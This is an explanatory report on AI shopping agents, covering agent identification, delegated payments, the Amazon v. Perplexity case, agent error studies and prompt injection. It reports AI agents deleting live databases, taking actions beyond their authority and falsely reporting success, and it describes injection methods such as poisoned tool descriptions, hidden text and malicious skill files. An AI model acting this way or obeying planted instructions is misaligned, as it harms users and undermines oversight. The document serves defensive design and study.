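Web Bot Auth replaces the copyable name with a signature that only the agent's operator can produce. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, and it builds on an existing standard for signing web requests. If a company at `assistant.example` runs the agent, the process works like this:

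1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software uses the private key to sign a short text that includes the railway's domain and an expiry time.
3. The railway finds the company's address in the request, fetches the public key and checks that the signature is valid and current.
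4. The railway decides what this operator's agents may do.

A signed request looks roughly like this, with the long codes shortened:

```http
GET /fares?from=Ghent&to=Cologne HTTP/1.1
Host: railway.example
Signature-Agent: "https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796468400;expires=1796468460;
  keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...:
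```

The signature covers the two items in the first bracket, the railway's domain (`@authority`) and the operator's address. A hotel that receives a signed request can't reuse the signature at the railway, because the domain wouldn't match. The two times are 60 seconds apart, so a copied signature soon expires. The signature doesn't cover the path `/fares` or the contents of a form. Somebody who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the railway within that minute, unless the railway accepts each signature only once or the operator signs those parts too.

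A valid signature proves that the request came from somebody who holds the private key of `assistant.example`. It doesn't prove that a customer asked for a ticket or that the company is honest. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key, so the railway still needs a list of operators it trusts. A missing signature doesn't prove that the request came from an agent, because customers who browse by hand don't sign their requests either.

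Signing is easiest for an operator that runs its agents' browsers on its own servers. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. If the agent runs on the customer's computer, the operator can't safely include its private key in the software, because any user could extract it. The operator would have to sign each request remotely or issue a separate key for each installation.

Operators also have a reason not to sign. Amazon wanted Comet's agent to identify itself, which Amazon said would allow it to block the agent. Unless sites promise to admit agents that identify themselves, an operator may complete more purchases by staying anonymous.

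### Delegated access instead of a shared login

The railway needs a different mechanism, OAuth, to learn what the customer has allowed. This standard already lets people connect, say, a calendar app to their email account without giving the app their password. The agent's software sends the customer to the railway's own login page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. These might be `fares:read` and `tickets:buy`, but not `account:edit`. The customer logs in and approves the list. The railway then returns a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token, and the agent includes the token in each API request. If the agent tries to change the account's email address, the railway's server refuses because the token lacks the `account:edit` scope.

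| | Password | Logged-in browser | OAuth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Whatever the customer can | Whatever the open session allows | What the approved scopes allow |
| When access ends | When the customer changes the password | When the session ends | When the token expires, unless the software renews it |
| How to stop it early | Change the password | Log out or close the browser | Revoke this agent's access |
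| Whom the railway sees | The customer | The customer | The agent's software, acting for the customer |

A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token. It also makes revocation take effect sooner, because some servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If tokens last ten minutes, the agent loses access within ten minutes of the customer revoking it. The software can hold a second token to get new ones, and revoking access cancels that token too.

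The dispute over Muse shows what happens without such a system. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they are kept in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true, since Meta's systems can store a password without giving it to the model. Perplexity says Comet stores logins only on the customer's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Neither company would need the password if the shop offered OAuth. MCP's authorisation rules also build on OAuth, so the railway could use the same permissions for its MCP server.

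However, ordinary scopes are too broad for the train ticket. `tickets:buy` lets an agent buy the €74 refundable fare, the €59 fixed fare or a €300 first-class seat. An extension to OAuth lets software request narrower permission, such as one payment up to a stated sum, but it works only if both the software and the service support it.

### Spending limits that other companies can check

Two payment protocols from September 2025 address this gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements of what the customer has authorised. In Google's first published version, the process depends on whether the customer is present for the purchase.

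If the customer is present, the agent finds the flexible fare and the railway signs a description of the basket, including the price of €74. The customer checks and signs it too, using a key on their phone or computer. This "cart mandate" records that both sides agreed to the same purchase. If the customer will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" beforehand, such as one for a single refundable ticket from Ghent to Cologne on 14 May, costing at most €79.99. The agent can then buy a matching ticket without them. The bank and card network receive a further mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

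The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, focuses on checkout. The agent asks the railway to open a checkout session, and the railway replies with the basket and total. Once the customer confirms, the payment provider issues a token that works only for the railway, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The railway charges the token and never receives the card number from the agent. OpenAI and Stripe designed the protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT, but other agents can also use it.

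A limit on payment isn't the same as a record of what the customer wanted. Suppose the provider sets the token's maximum at €79.99:

| What the agent tries to buy | Payment token | Intent mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible fare, €74 | Payment goes through | Matches |
| Fixed fare, €59 | Payment goes through | Doesn't match, because the fare isn't refundable |
| Flexible first-class fare, €95 | Provider refuses | Doesn't match, because the fare is too expensive |

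The mandate prevents the €59 mistake only if somebody checks the basket against it before taking payment. Otherwise, it is only evidence for a later complaint. Software can do this check if the mandate has separate fields for the price and refund terms, and the first version of AP2 included a field for requiring refundable items. A condition written only in prose, such as "not too early in the morning", needs a person or another model to interpret it.

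A signature also can't show that the customer read the mandate or that the agent described the ticket accurately. If the agent types a card number into the railway's ordinary payment page, neither protocol applies. A confirmation step is a better way to catch some of these errors.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

These mechanisms help when the site and the agent's operator want to cooperate. Amazon and Perplexity don't, and their lawsuit is the leading test so far of whether a site can use the law to keep a customer's agent out.

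Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's launch that its AI products could not use the store. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently and demanded that it stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. In the complaint, Amazon called the agent's access trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). It argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, and that the hidden agent put customers' data at risk.

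Perplexity replied that the agent belongs to the customer. It wrote that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", Customer Experience Dive reported. It also accused Amazon of protecting its income from advertisements and sponsored results, which an agent may skip. Amazon does have competing interests. PPC Land notes that the company offers its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys products from other companies' websites.

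On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon's systems with agents and to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day (2026). She relied on a 2016 decision in favour of Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that had kept using customers' accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop. Her order was a preliminary injunction, meant to apply until the case was decided, but it never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused it on 17 March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

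On 4 August three appeals judges cancelled the injunction. They held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, which the CFAA requires. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the technical facts behind the ruling. Comet's agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. Power Ventures' own systems, by contrast, had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

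The judges concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the agent's help. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminally liable for using an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the agent might not choose the best price or product.

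The ruling is narrow. The judges left open claims based on contract or other civil wrongs, and said that an agent might be treated differently if it had more autonomy or if its operator communicated directly with the site. An agent in a remote browser, like those that Cloudflare hosts, could therefore carry more legal risk than one on the customer's laptop. That would give operators a reason to run agents on customers' laptops, where they are harder to identify with Web Bot Auth.

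Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin writes that the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that the judges had the facts wrong, the argument about access could reopen too. No court has yet made a final decision on Amazon's claims.

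The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Muse's users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The August ruling limits one way of suing over agents but doesn't prevent such blocks. A footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

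### Refusing an agent and sending one

Sites have good reasons to want control over agents. The railway can't shut out attackers if any unknown program can claim to be a customer's assistant. It also has to deal with the complaints when an agent buys the wrong fare. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's or an airline's decision not to take part.

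The comparison fits a travel agency that resells the railway's tickets under its own name, but it fits less well when an agent fills in a form on the customer's own computer, using the customer's account. The customer could have bought the same ticket by hand or asked a relative to. WebKit regards agents as a kind of assistive technology, and a railway that refused all of them might shut out people who can't easily use its booking page. A right to refuse would also let a dominant shop keep out tools that compare its prices or ignore its advertisements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) adds that a broad reading of computer crime law would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to collect information.

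Contract law doesn't settle the dispute. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if every site can set binding conditions on how people visit, ordinary users could break them without knowing. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has stated its wishes clearly. He says server operators need some power to keep others out, but tend to claim too much.

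The case for requiring agents to identify themselves is stronger than the case for letting sites refuse them for any reason. Identification helps a railway investigate fraud and trace a faulty agent to its operator, and it does the customer little harm as long as the railway still sells the ticket. But a rule requiring only identification would mostly help sites that want to exclude agents. Operators would have more reason to accept the rule if sites could turn agents away only on stated grounds, such as fraud or excessive traffic. Neither Web Bot Auth nor the August ruling imposes that condition.

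The American ruling doesn't bind courts in Belgium and Germany, where the railway sells tickets. Meanwhile, the railway can set its own policy. It could let any agent search for fares at a reasonable request rate, and require an OAuth token with a spending limit for purchases through its API. On the booking page, it could ask agents to sign their requests without treating unsigned requests as hostile. If it refuses an agent, it should give the reason in ordinary page text, so that the agent can explain the refusal to the customer, who can then buy the ticket by hand.

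## Mistakes agents make and how an interface can limit the damage

An agent with permission to buy a ticket can still buy the wrong one, even when nobody is attacking or misleading it. The table sorts such accidents by what goes wrong:

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting on an outdated view | The fare rises from €74 to €89 while the agent is choosing its next action, and it buys anyway |
| Choosing the wrong control | The traveller asks the agent to log out, and it closes the account |
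| Reading silence as failure | No confirmation appears, so the agent pays again |
| Reporting success that didn't happen | The agent fills in the refund form, never presses "Submit", and says the money is on its way |
| Accepting defaults | The agent leaves a box ticked and buys travel insurance |
| Exceeding the instruction | The traveller wants to cancel the outward journey, and the agent presses "Cancel booking", which cancels the return too |

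### Prices that change while the agent is thinking

Chen and Wang's agent missed a button that had moved, but a price can change while the layout stays the same. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten popular open-source agents in 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had checked it. All ten agents failed all nine cases in which a price, a stock level or a deadline changed. In the other five cases, only the layout changed. Three agents that pick out elements by reference passed all five, and the other seven agents failed them all.

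A model typically needs 5 to 15 seconds for each reasoning step, and the researchers timed their own pages to change during that time. The results therefore show what happens when a page changes while the model is reasoning, but provide little evidence of how often this happens.

Jiang and colleagues then had one agent's harness record every relevant change to the page while the model was reasoning, and stop the action if it recorded any. This prevented all the failures in ten runs of each case and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning in the agent's prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. However, the harness can also stop a purchase needlessly when an advertisement refreshes.

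The check still leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds. The railway can close this gap on its server by requiring each purchase request to include the price the agent expects to pay, and refusing the request if the fare has changed.

### Wrong controls and false reports of success

*WebSP-Eval*, a study by Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues in the 2026 *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, tested eight models on 200 security and privacy tasks across 28 live websites, mostly in logged-in accounts. Typical tasks were turning off tracking cookies and making a profile private. Without directions to the right page, Gemini 3 Pro completed 82.5% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 44% and the open model Gemma 3 27B 20%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

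Toggles, the on-off switches common on settings pages, caused many of the errors. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each mishandled the toggle itself in 49 of the 98 tasks that had one, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 18. Clicking a toggle reverses the setting, so an agent that clicks without checking can turn on marketing emails that its user wanted off. In 62 tasks run from both starting positions, models often clicked even when the setting was already right. A tool such as `set_marketing_emails(false)` would avoid this because it has the same result from either position.

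One wrong choice was much more serious. Asked to sign out of Pinterest, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the account.

The researchers also read a sample of failed attempts from every model. These are the combined counts for 288 attempts, some of which had several faults:

| What went wrong | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't reach the right page or section | 157 | 55% |
| Took its own actions for a success | 135 | 47% |
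| Misread a control's state | 94 | 33% |
| Did only part of the task | 49 | 17% |
| Repeated the same actions in a loop | 16 | 6% |

In 76 attempts, the agent misread a control and then reported success without checking the result. Other false reports came from a missed last step. On the games site Steam, Gemini 3 Pro switched off two settings correctly but didn't scroll down to "Save Changes", so the site never saved the changes. GPT-5 mini made the opposite mistake when it kept opening and closing a cookie notice after setting the cookies as requested. At the railway's checkout, an agent that repeats a finished step in this way could buy a second ticket unless the purchase request includes an idempotency key.

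In BrowserArena, 98 participants set tasks for pairs of agents, chose the better result and marked individual steps as right or wrong. Anupam and colleagues used this feedback to identify three recurring problems: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and agents going straight to a remembered address when a search might have led to an easier site.

A follow-up test used 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which shows a privacy banner. DeepSeek-R1 never noticed the banner, yet it reported success on 54% of the tasks, more than any other model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed it every time and reported success on 2.5%. The success rates are based on the agents' own reports, not on a check of their answers. Some of DeepSeek-R1's reports may have been true, because it read the page's elements as text and could have found headlines behind the banner.

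The railway can make false reports of a booking easier to catch by issuing a booking reference only after payment. A harness can then require the reference before showing the traveller a confirmation.

### Defaults and extra actions

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three older models on three cookie banner designs, with ten trials for each model and design. One design was a strip at the foot of the page that the models could ignore, and another blocked the page until they made a choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted all cookies in every trial of both designs. GPT-4o ignored the strip but accepted all cookies in eight of ten trials when the banner blocked the page. No model accepted cookies from the third design, which used sensational language to press for consent, and none opened the detailed settings in any trial. The railway should therefore leave optional extras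 unticked and show the final price with a list of any extras the agent has added.

Agents can also do more than anyone asked, if the software lets them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if it falls outside what the user explicitly or implicitly authorised and either changes something or reads sensitive data. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds project files, rubbish and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the passwords.

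The same model behaved very differently in different harnesses. The table shows the share of up to 500 scenarios in which the agent overstepped:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three harnesses ran with few restrictions. It also completed the most tasks, 74.8% against 70% to 74%, so its caution did not visibly reduce the work it completed. However, its overstepping figures leave out runs that timed out. The overstepping rates for the other three are probably too high. When people checked a sample of 50 runs, they disagreed with the automatic marking on about a quarter of the runs it had flagged. All the false alarms were of one type, which was common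 in the less restricted harnesses.

In a smaller test, Claude Code overstepped less often when the request stated the limits. It overstepped in 0% to 4% of 76 scenarios, depending on the model, when the request included a paragraph on what the user had consented to, compared with 16% to 21% without the paragraph. But the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios.

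Business software often has explicit rules about what must not happen. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 2,640 attempts at tasks with at least one such rule, in customer relationship management software. Agents broke a rule in 8.8% of attempts and fully succeeded in 66.8%. In most of the failed attempts, the agent broke no rules but left out something the task required, so a test that counts only broken rules would miss these failures.

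Other groups have begun to test for side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) mentions ClashBench, which measures whether an agent will disrupt a running job in order to finish a new one.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
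|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails about two in five 50-step tasks. The tasks in WebSP-Eval needed about five actions on average, not counting scrolling and waiting. At that length, Gemini 3 Pro's 82.5% task success rate corresponds to roughly 96% per action.

The formula treats mistakes as independent, but one mistake often causes others. An agent that opens the wrong booking may get every later step wrong. The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects four out of five mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.8%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. Clear error messages, lasting confirmations and a visible way back can therefore make an agent much more likely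 to finish a long task, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

Ramesh and colleagues also repeated a selection of tasks weighted towards earlier failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 90% of them at least once in three attempts, but only 51% all three times.

### What human users used to catch

Many interfaces rely partly on their human users to limit damage. A red "Delete account" button makes a customer hesitate, but an agent that reads the accessibility tree sees it in the same form as "Save". People are also slow, so someone who means to cancel one booking and starts cancelling ten may notice after the second, while an agent may cancel all ten before anybody looks. A customer who sees a total of €740 for a €74 ticket will probably stop, even without instructions to do so.

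In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, who works for the cloud hosting company Railway, makes a similar argument about software developers. Developers know that "production", the live system, matters more than "staging", a copy for testing, even when an API treats the two alike. A developer who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. This is one company's observation, which it made while explaining how an agent had deleted a customer's data through its API.

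### Two deleted databases

Qu and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a deployment task, destroying more than 1,200 records. The agent had permission to change live data. If it had worked on a separate copy, the same mistake would have done little damage.

The incident that Abdelwahab describes happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found an access token for Railway on a developer's computer, decided that deleting a storage volume would help with an unrelated problem, and deleted it with a single request. The volume held the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

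The agent made the decision, but Railway's interface contributed in three ways:

- **No undo in the API.** When someone deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, the company kept it for 48 hours. The API deleted it at once.
- **An overly broad token.** The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered narrower ones, but Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.
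- **Backups tied to the data.** PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained that the same call wiped the backups, which were on the same volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Abdelwahab says that the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway also kept copies elsewhere.

Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

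Another customer had already lost a volume through the API on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the recovery period covered only the dashboard, and quoted the API documentation's warning that deletion was permanent. It is unclear whether an agent sent that request. The railway that sells tickets should check that every route to an action has the same protection. If its booking page allows free cancellation for 30 minutes, its API and tools should too.

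### Undo and delay

Abdelwahab describes a simple process for delayed deletion. It marks the volume as due for deletion, calculates when to delete it, and waits. If nobody cancels before then, it deletes the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents this as protection against both runaway scripts and overeager agents.

The 48-hour delay soon confused a user called meirelon, who complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletion requests reported success but did nothing. The requests had worked, but the volumes stayed in the list during the delay, so meirelon kept resending the requests. An agent could easily do the same. The response should include a message such as "Scheduled for deletion on 16 May at 10:00. It will stay in the list until then."

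In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another customer couldn't restart a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. The customer was told that customers couldn't speed up the deletion.

A railway that allows free cancellation also has to hold seats for people who may give them up, and it can't offer a 30-minute cancellation window on a train that leaves in ten minutes. Some actions can't be usefully undone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked it. If the report had gone online, deleting it later would not have restored control over its contents.

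### Previews, limits and test copies

A preview, or dry run, shows what an action would do without doing it. The railway could add a preview tool that returns this:

```text
Preview p-381, valid for 2 minutes
1 adult, Ghent to Cologne, 14 May
Flexible fare, refundable for a €5 fee
Extras: none
Total: €74. Nothing has been charged.
```

The purchase tool would then accept only a preview code. If the fare had changed or the two minutes had passed, the server would reject the code and the agent would need a new preview. This deals with both outdated prices and unwanted extras. It requires an extra call, and the railway must either hold the seat or risk refusing a customer who was ready to pay. It won't help if the agent has misunderstood the request and approves its own preview. A harness can do better by comparing the total and the refund terms with the traveller's limits.

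A spending limit caps how much an agent can spend by mistake. With a daily limit of €80, the agent can buy one €74 ticket but not a duplicate. However, the traveller would have to raise the limit to book a second trip that day.

Rate limits are more useful for actions that an agent can repeat quickly. In another session that Anthropic describes, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs, before the automatic check stopped it. At a maximum of ten pods a minute, the job would have taken over three hours, long enough for somebody to notice. The limit would also slow down an administrator who wanted to stop all 2,000.

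Developers can limit the damage by having an agent work on a test copy, but only if it can't reach the live system from there. The PocketOS agent could, because it found a token that worked on both systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing, or running the agent in an isolated environment, "safe but high-maintenance", because developers have to configure each new capability. A traveller's agent must also eventually use the live site, because a test site can't issue a valid train ticket.

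An interface can also reserve some actions for people. According to its documentation, Railway has a command for deleting files that will not run when an AI agent calls it. This works only if the software recognises the agent and the agent cannot reach the files another way.

Abdelwahab also says that an agent can't go rogue on Railway's MCP server because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. That goes too far, since an agent can misuse any tool in the set that changes or deletes something. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's built-in agent deleted the database and the disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody has publicly confirmed the report.

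### Asking a person first

Human confirmation can catch any of these mistakes if the person reads what they are approving. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code on a coding job. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of a person reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

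Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they worked in an environment set up for the study and none of their own code was at risk. People may look more closely when their own money is involved. But in the company's usage data, real users show a similar habit, approving 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which give them something to judge and come up far less often than requests to run a single command.

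Even people who check an agent's work can miss its mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 participants who supervised coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in a way that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

People also find it hard to monitor an agent as it works. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants saw the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the page changed so fast. Several developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because it was too long or took too much attention. About half of the developers in the accompanying survey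 set restrictions before the agent starts.

Better records of the agent's steps may help only up to a point. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on ways of presenting those steps. One difficulty it identifies is that people's idea of a correct result is subjective and changes as they go. A traveller who asked for any refundable ticket under €80 may see a 5:40 a.m. departure and realise they also want to leave later.

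The railway should therefore ask for approval rarely, and ask about the result of the action. A request such as "Allow `railway_buy_ticket`?" gives the traveller nothing to check, while the preview shows the date, the refund terms and the total. Searches need no approval. Confirmations add steps, as Gao found, and the last cheap seat may sell before the traveller responds. To avoid that, the traveller could let the agent buy any flexible fare up to €79.99 without asking, but require approval for any other ticket.

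## Hidden instructions in pages and tools

An agent shopping for a train ticket also reads text that neither the traveller nor the railway wrote, such as other passengers' reviews on the railway's website. Someone could post a review that instructs AI agents to recommend another company's service or to enter the passenger's details on a different website. A person would find the review odd and ignore it, but an agent may follow the instruction as if the traveller had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

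### One stream of text

The formula for the agent loop has separate symbols for the traveller's instruction, $i$, and the observation, $o_t$, but the model receives both in one sequence of tokens, along with the harness's system prompt and the tool definitions. It generates its next action from the whole sequence. Google Chrome (2026) attributes the vulnerability to this in its security advice for sites that offer WebMCP tools, and adds that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself.

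Harnesses mark where each part begins, and model makers train their models to give the user's part more weight. But the model learns this weighting from examples, and no software enforces it. Web developers once had a similar problem with databases, when a visitor could type a database command into a search box and the database would run it. They solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. This fix isn't available for a language model, which receives instructions and page text through the same input.

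An agent also cannot ignore every instruction on a page, because a traveller would want it to follow one like "Enter your discount card number before choosing a fare." Attackers rely on agents taking direction from what they read, which is also why the warning in Microsoft's release notes changed what a coding agent did in all five runs.

### Where outsiders' text gets in

An honest site has many places where other people can write:

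| Place | Who writes there | Example on the ticket site |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and comments | Any customer | The review of the 9:12 |
| Listings | Partners and sellers | A hotel's description beside the search results |
| File names | Anyone who can upload a file | A photo attached to a complaint |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the data that the tool returns | The same review, returned by a `read_reviews` tool |
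| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | Another company's script that adds a seat-map tool |

The group that drafts WebMCP sorts the attacks by whether the instructions are in a tool's description ("tool poisoning"), its output or its input, according to minutes from W3C (2025). Instructions in the input threaten the railway itself. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a Microsoft presentation (Huang, 2025), notes that the danger is greatest when a site's own agent handles the input. If the railway uses a model to read refund requests, a dishonest customer can write instructions into the request form.

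A poisoned description can work even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model reads the definition of every tool it has loaded. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned about tools that change after a user approves them, and about malicious servers that intercept calls meant for a trusted server connected to the same agent.

A dishonest site may be able to collect personal data through a tool's parameters, without any hidden instruction. Huang compares a shop's function that takes a dress size and a price with one that also takes age, pregnancy and location. An agent that knows these details about its user may fill them in, and the site then gets them without asking the user.

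Attackers already plant instructions for AI agents on real websites. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They had three models vote on about 1.09 million pages, which identified injections in 58,036 of them (5.3%). An automatic filter had already flagged most of these pages, so 5.3% is not the share of the web that contains attacks. After further checks, the researchers built a test set with 32,187 of these injections and another 6,488 from an earlier collection. In about a quarter of the whole set, the injection and the page had no language in common, usually because the instruction was in English and the page wasn't.

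### Content that only the agent receives

A traveller who watches the agent work could at least notice the review. Other text reaches the agent without appearing on the traveller's screen. Some of it is in transparent elements or `aria-label` attributes, which an agent can read in the accessibility tree. Text can also be in a Markdown copy of the page, which few customers will open. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group points out in notes on the February 2026 draft of WebMCP that the browser gives no visible sign when a page registers tools.

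A site that recognises agents can also send them a different page from the one people see, so agents take a risk when they identify themselves. A railway can use a Web Bot Auth signature to trace a faulty agent, but a dishonest ticket seller can use it to choose which visitors get the altered page.

Content meant only for agents can be harmless and useful, such as a Markdown copy of a page without its menus. But the traveller has nothing to compare it with. If a seller's page shows people a €5 cancellation fee and the agent version omits it, the agent will tell the traveller that cancellation is free, and the traveller will have no reason to doubt it. Chen and colleagues' test doesn't measure this risk, because they kept only injections that also appeared in a screenshot of the page.

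### Success rates in 2026

Attack success rates against Anthropic's browser agents have fallen quickly in the company's published tests. Anthropic tested its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with the browser extension's improved safeguards. For Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports one success in 148 without safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, in July, The Decoder reported no successes across 129 browser scenarios, citing the system card, Anthropic's published document on the model's tests. The true rate on similar attacks could still be as high as 2.3%, given only 129 scenarios.

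In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection. Comparing companies is harder because OpenAI's card for the older GPT-5.2 included injection tests but, according to VentureBeat, didn't give separate rates for browser agents or results for repeated attempts.

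Outside researchers have also found that current models resist ready-made attacks. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) ran 140 hand-written, multi-step attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser. None worked, which puts the true success rate below about 2.6%. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, and Saban attributes much of the difference to their use of program-optimised attack text. But when Saban put the instructions in a skill file for a coding agent, the same models followed them in up to 100% of cases. Developers install skills so that agents will follow them, which probably makes a malicious one harder to recognise.

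Chen and colleagues tested how often optimised injections succeed. They gave seven models 1,024 tasks each and first tried an injection from their collection. If it failed, other models studied the agent's behaviour and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded. The last two columns separate attacks that needed only a false answer from those that had to change something, such as a file or a message.

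| Model | Original text | After rewriting | False answer | Changed something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
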